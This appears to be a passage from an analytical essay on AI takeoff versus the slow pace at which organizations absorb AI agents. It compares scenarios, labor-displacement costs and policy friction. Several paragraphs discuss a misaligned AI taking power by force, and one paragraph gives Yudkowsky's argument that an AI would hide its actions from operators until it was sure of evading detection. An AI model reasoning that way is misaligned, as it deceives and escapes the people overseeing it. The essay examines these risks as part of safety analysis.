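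This is evidence against sudden jumps in ability, but the sonic boom argument doesn't depend on them. Suppose organizations won't hand over a task until an agent succeeds 95% of the time. If success rates rise together on most tasks, many tasks will pass 95% within a few years of each other. Steady progress can therefore produce a fairly sudden change in use, though it would at least give organizations time to see the change coming.

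Davidson claims only that the lack of time for reorganization narrows the gap between partial and full automation, which seems right. The stronger claim that AI has almost no effect until it can do everything already looks wrong for programming. It could still hold for work that is harder to divide, though agents that help with reorganizing would weaken the claim there too.

### Impact that does not wait for human decisions

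In the model, agents affect only the work that people hand over to them, but a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might act without permission. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents almost all economic impact until such an AI takes power by force. The impact takeoff would then be far faster than the capabilities takeoff, and people watching economic statistics would have no warning.

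In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time before people receive it is "bureaucratic time". A better AI can't shorten the bureaucratic time until it can get around the bureaucracy, so Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay close to its usual rate until AI abruptly kills everyone.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason why gradual progress might lead to a sudden change in behavior. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would probably catch it. A slightly more capable AI that was sure it could hide everything might act immediately.

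Christiano expects a smoother path. Sarma and colleagues summarize the gradual view, in which weaker systems would transform the world before the strongest ones exist, and people would see the effects of each advance before the next. Slow absorption weakens this argument. If approval takes years, weaker systems can't transform much before stronger ones arrive. But laboratory tests of weaker systems can still provide warnings, even if few companies use those systems.

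Slow absorption therefore offers limited protection against an advanced AI that is misaligned and able to take power, though none of this shows that advanced AI will be either. Slow organizations give agents less access to bank accounts, factories and weapons, so an AI has fewer ways to start taking power. But they also have less experience of how agents fail, and perhaps weaker defenses. Laboratories absorb agents fastest, and an AI inside one doesn't have to wait for an insurer's approval.

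### Three scenarios compared

Davidson gives several reasons why the speed of takeoff matters. People need time to notice dangerous failures, and safety researchers need time to study similar AI systems before the dangerous ones exist. Progress also needs time to spread, or a few organizations may gain most of the power. The three scenarios differ in how much time they allow for each of these.

| | Warning time | Shifts in power | Time for correction |
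|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradual:** absorption stays slow, or keeps up with steady progress | Years of visible effects at work | Rivals have time to copy the leaders | Several attempts at each law or procedure |
| **Abrupt after delay:** absorption speeds up once a large overhang exists | Years, but mostly from tests of AI rather than economic statistics | Prepared organizations pull ahead quickly | A year or two once the jump begins |
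| **Fast in laboratories only:** most organizations can't buy the best models | Whatever laboratories disclose or outsiders can infer | The laboratories, and any government that can direct them | Little for outsiders, unless laboratories slow down |

In the second scenario, anybody can try the agents that organizations aren't using. A government could test them on its tax records years before its tax office was ready for them, and could train staff or write rules in advance. This access gives officials early warning, but they will miss it if they wait for unemployment or growth figures to change. As Davidson notes, economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

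When only the laboratories move fast, outsiders can't run such tests. This scenario can also turn into the second one if laboratories start selling what they have built, because the public would then encounter several years of progress at once.

How much power a lead brings depends on what AI can do with it. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate factories and chip production before it can improve that quickly, so people outside the laboratories see more of the change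 as it happens. Even on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognizable within a few years.

Cotra thinks many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but don't expect it to speed up technology much. If they are right, a laboratory that is six months ahead gains a commercial lead that rivals can close. But if six months of AI progress brought weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, the laboratory's government could probably impose its will on other countries, however slowly insurers and hospitals absorbed AI.

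Armed forces could be an exception to slow absorption in all three scenarios. European states controlled most of the Americas and many of the main sea routes by 1700, long before economic growth took off. Power can therefore shift substantially before a new technology noticeably raises economic output.

### The case for preserving friction

Obstacles to adoption give people time to adapt. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) estimates the value of this time by comparing two paths that end with AI doing the same amount of work. AI goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual use in 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one.

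Workers who lose their jobs have to go through a retraining system that can handle 2.6% of the workforce a year. Job losses peak at that same rate on the slower path, but at nearly 9% on the faster path, where the queue for retraining grows and some people give up. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the workforce is 8% on the slower path and 26% on the faster one.

Each additional displaced worker also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. At the peak of the slower path, each one costs the others a total of about 1.3 years of average earnings. The firm that automated the job doesn't pay that cost, so automating early can be profitable for the firm and still harmful overall.

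Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is worthwhile if full adoption would raise labor productivity by at least 7.2%. The paper's figures imply that AI eventually does about 35% of all work, and a technology that powerful could well bring a larger gain. So the model doesn't show that slower adoption is better overall. But Levy Yeyati gives a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same weight as a dollar gained by a shareholder, and someone who cares more about the worker would require a larger productivity gain to justify the faster path.

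More retraining would also help, because with enough of it the faster path is worthwhile at a gain of only 3.4%. But when retraining is very scarce, many workers drop out even on the slower path, so slowing down protects fewer of them.

This is an argument for a smooth transition, but friction doesn't always produce one. If the absorption time falls from ten years to one after a long delay, organizations hand over about 50% of all tasks in a single year. By Levy Yeyati's reasoning, that could be worse for displaced workers than quick absorption from the start. The retraining system would probably also be small after three years in which few workers were displaced.

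### The case for reducing it

OpenAI has argued that it is safest to develop advanced AI early and let it improve slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its two writers have no connection to OpenAI and don't fully accept its case. In this argument, if people use AI as it improves, developers learn how it fails, regulators can respond to real products, and the public gets practice living with it. Holding it back risks a sudden jump later. Safety work is also most useful when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so a month of it during takeoff is worth more than a month before.

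One commenter on the post guesses that a pause gaining six months now would lose about three months later, during takeoff. Another thinks that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research as time now. If both are right, the pause would lose five times as much value as it gained. If the first guess is right but time during takeoff is less than twice as valuable, the pause would be worthwhile. Both numbers are guesses, so the calculation only shows which two quantities the two sides would have to agree on.

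The post is mainly about unused computing power, which could let AI's abilities jump. A deployment overhang consists of abilities that already exist, so reducing it doesn't by itself make AI more capable. But it does earn laboratories money that they can spend on speeding up research. If this revenue lets agents in the small model reach 100% of tasks in two years instead of three, and the absorption time is two years, the largest change in a single year is about 24 points instead of 21. That is still less than half of the jump after a long delay, but safety researchers would have a year less to work.

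Another objection in the comments is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The objection applies less to absorption, since firms and governments decide how to use agents. However, a government that removes obstacles to reduce the overhang can't easily put them back if the agents turn out to be unsafe.

### Which friction smooths the change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that rules written for rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may not control the risks. The small model is a reason to ask whether a particular obstacle would survive a crisis and whether anyone uses the time it provides.

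Friction such as a ban on agents in government offices is likely to make the transition abrupt. Officials could lift the ban in a day if a rival country pulled ahead. Until then, the overhang between what agents can do and what they are used for would grow, and staff would learn nothing about the agents. A rule that agents must pass tests on real cases, with people checking a sample of their decisions, takes longer to satisfy than a ban takes to lift, but each test leaves the organization better prepared. Officials under pressure might drop that rule too, though they would at least have some evidence about which agents to trust.

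An insurer could let agents settle claims of up to $500 and raise the limit every six months if customers win few appeals. Claims handlers would have time to retire, retrain or move to disputed claims, and the insurer could lower the limit again after a bad month. A competitor might forbid agents until 2030 and then let them settle all claims. Both could reach full automation in the same year, but the competitor would have to deal with all its agents' mistakes at once, just after dismissing the people who knew how to correct them.
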